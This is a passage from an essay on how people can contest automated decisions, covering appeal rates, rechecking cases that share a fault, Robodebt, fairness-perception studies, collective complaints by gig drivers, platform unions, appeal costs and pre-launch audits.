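Suppose a ride-hailing company's software wrongly suspends 10,000 drivers. If 5% of them appeal and 80% of those succeed, the company corrects 400 cases. Clearer letters and simpler forms might raise the appeal rate to 20%, which would correct 1,600 cases and leave 8,400 drivers suspended. But if all the mistakes come from the same fault, such as a map that does not show a closed road, the company could fix the map, recheck every case and correct nearly all of them.

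Few people have to appeal for this to work. At the original rates, each wrongly suspended driver has a 4% chance of appealing and winning. If a fault affects 100 drivers who act independently, the chance that at least one wins is 1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰ ≈ 98%. With ten drivers, the chance is only 34%, so rare faults would often go unnoticed. Rechecking also cannot find a mistake that is unique to one person, such as a stranger's debt on a borrower's file.

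A duty to recheck other cases must apply when the provider concedes an appeal as well as when it loses one. Otherwise the provider could correct the decision for each person who complains and leave everyone else's case alone, as the Australian government did when it accepted tribunal rulings against Robodebt without appealing.

Rechecking also makes errors less profitable. In the earlier example of 1,000 wrong debts, the provider gained 475,000 by skipping checks that cost 100,000, because only 20 people appealed. If one successful appeal cancels all 1,000 debts, the provider collects nothing and loses the 20,000 it spent on handling appeals, which is still less than the checks would have cost. If it also had to pay compensation of 100 for each wrong debt, it would lose 120,000, and preventing the errors would be cheaper.

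Abiri similarly wants remedies to fix the rule as well as the outcome. Cancelling the debts does not stop the provider from issuing another 1,000 next year with the same formula.

### What people value in an appeal

Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, asked 267 people to judge how a bank had treated Kim, a fictional customer whose loan application it had rejected. Each participant read one of 24 versions of the story, which differed in whether the bank explained its decision, whether an employee oversaw the software, whether and how Kim could appeal, and whether the loan was for a house or a holiday.

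Being able to appeal made the procedure seem fairer and accounted for about 14% of the variation in fairness ratings that the other factors left unexplained. The researchers found no evidence that oversight by an employee made any difference. Explanations improved ratings of the information Kim received.

Even so, participants doubted that Kim had much of a say. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated Kim's voice in the process at −1.84 without an appeal, and at −0.81 or −0.65 with one, depending on its form. They read that an appeal was available but never saw one decided, so a bank that rejected every appeal could have received the same ratings. Vaccaro and colleagues had earlier found that none of the appeal designs they tested made decisions seem fairer.

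For *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who rent out their homes about what they would need to contest an algorithmic decision. They showed each person a fictional letter from the city, based on a system that Amsterdam had designed but not put into use. The letter accused the recipient of illegal holiday letting, warned of a penalty of up to €21,750 and gave six weeks to object by phone. Participants wanted to know who was responsible for the system and wanted officials to help them understand the accusation. They also wanted support from the authority and from other people in their position. The sample is too small to show how common these wishes are, but a complaint form with a text box would satisfy few of them.

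### Acting together

People in the same position can offer each other evidence as well as sympathy. Suppose hiring software accepts 30% of younger applicants and rejects everyone over 55. One rejected 58-year-old cannot tell this from bad luck. But suppose 20 equally qualified applicants over 55 compare results and find that the software rejected them all. If it treated them like younger applicants, the probability of that would be 0.7²⁰, or less than one in a thousand. Stewart reports that in a 2023 case, an American regulator used the pattern of results to show that the tutoring company iTutorGroup's software was filtering out applicants over 55. The company settled for $365,000.

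Workers can gather such evidence themselves by pooling the personal data they are legally entitled to request, as 258 British Uber drivers did. Their combined data showed how Uber's share of fares had changed across the group, which one driver's file could not have shown.

An organisation can also complain on behalf of many people, as a French human rights group did for 171 Uber drivers. This spares most of them the work, and the company cannot end the case by restoring one account. The drivers may still need a class action to get compensation. Several submissions in Lyons and colleagues' study favoured class actions because they cost each person less than a separate case, and because software often affects people as members of a group. But class actions can be very slow, and many Robodebt victims are still waiting for compensation.

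*Platform Federalism* (Monteiro, 2026) proposes letting social media users bargain over the rules before any dispute arises. The proposal builds on Charlotte Garden's 2024 idea of platform unions, which would negotiate terms of use as trade unions negotiate pay. In Monteiro's version, assemblies that reflect a platform's membership would draw up demands and negotiate an agreement with the company. Communities such as Facebook groups would make most of their own rules, and the agreement would list the powers the company kept. To encourage companies to take part, the law could make their immunity from lawsuits over users' posts conditional on such an agreement.

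Communities could also decide to leave together and take their data with them. If 500 people move at once, they keep their connections to one another, so their threat to leave is more credible than one person's.

Monteiro also expects disputes to be easier to manage, because communities could bring them on behalf of their members. That would help a group that Facebook had closed, but it would do less for someone like Jasmine Ault, who lost her personal accounts. A community's own moderators can treat people unfairly too. Users would need protection while they organised, since Reddit has suspended communities that protested against it.

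### The cost of appeals

Providers often automate decisions to save money, and a good appeal system would use up some of the savings. Stewart estimates that Americans dispute about 8 million credit records a year, or 4% of 200 million borrowers, and that each dispute costs $5 to $10 to handle. That is only 20 to 40 cents a year per borrower, but the cost is low partly because the credit bureau often does little more than ask the company that supplied the data to check it.

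A careful review costs more, and many people will appeal decisions that were correct. Suppose the 10,000 wrongful suspensions are among 100,000 in total, 5% of all suspended drivers appeal, and each appeal costs €100. If the company corrects 400 mistakes, it pays €1,250 for each. That may be worthwhile for a driver who would otherwise lose months of income, but it would be excessive for a wrong bill of €20. If the company spends another €100,000 on rechecking similar cases and corrects 9,000 more mistakes, the average cost per correction falls to about €64.

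Freiesleben and colleagues reply that if a provider cannot properly support challenges to a decision, perhaps it should not automate that decision. This is persuasive for a welfare agency or a large bank, which saves money by removing staff who might have caught the mistakes. The requirement is harder on small businesses, whose limited resources Adobe raised in its submission to the Australian government, but these businesses could share an outside reviewer.

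AI could also flood providers with appeals. Landau and colleagues call for research on risks like this, such as bots that overwhelm agencies with comments. But a tool that writes a competent appeal in a minute would also remove much of the effort that now discourages people with good cases from appealing.

### Users with less time or skill

Appeals favour people who have free time and are good with forms. Landau and colleagues point out that many people on low incomes cannot afford a lawyer, and that free legal services are severely limited. Stewart concedes that most people may need professional help to test software, and suggests publicly funded testers and a standard set of tests run on request.

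Suppose half of the 10,000 wrongly suspended drivers are confident with forms and 9% of them appeal, while 1% of the other half do. If 80% of appeals succeed, the confident half gets 360 corrections and the other half gets 40. Simpler forms might help both groups without closing the gap. Rechecking every case with the same fault would nearly close it, because drivers who never appealed would benefit from the appeals of those who did.

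### Audits before launch

An audit before launch can prevent harm that an appeal can only repair. If it reduced wrongful suspensions from 10,000 to 2,000, it would spare 8,000 drivers, 20 times as many as the 400 who won their appeals. Those 8,000 drivers also wouldn't have to find the fault themselves. For a provider that can afford only an audit or an appeal process, this is a strong argument for the audit.

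But the remaining 2,000 drivers would still need a way to get their accounts back. Stewart notes that a rejected job applicant cannot use an audit's finding of a 3% difference between groups to show that the software misjudged her. For a similar reason, *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) predicts that applicants will value an audit less than an appeal, because an audit doesn't get anyone's application reconsidered.

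Audits before launch also miss faults that appear later. Landau and colleagues advise agencies to monitor how many people challenge a system's decisions and why, and to redesign or abandon it if the challenges reveal serious flaws. In Australia, the job-seeker software ignored officials' discretion to spare people the harshest penalty. No audit before launch could have found this fault, because Parliament created that discretion after the software was already in use.
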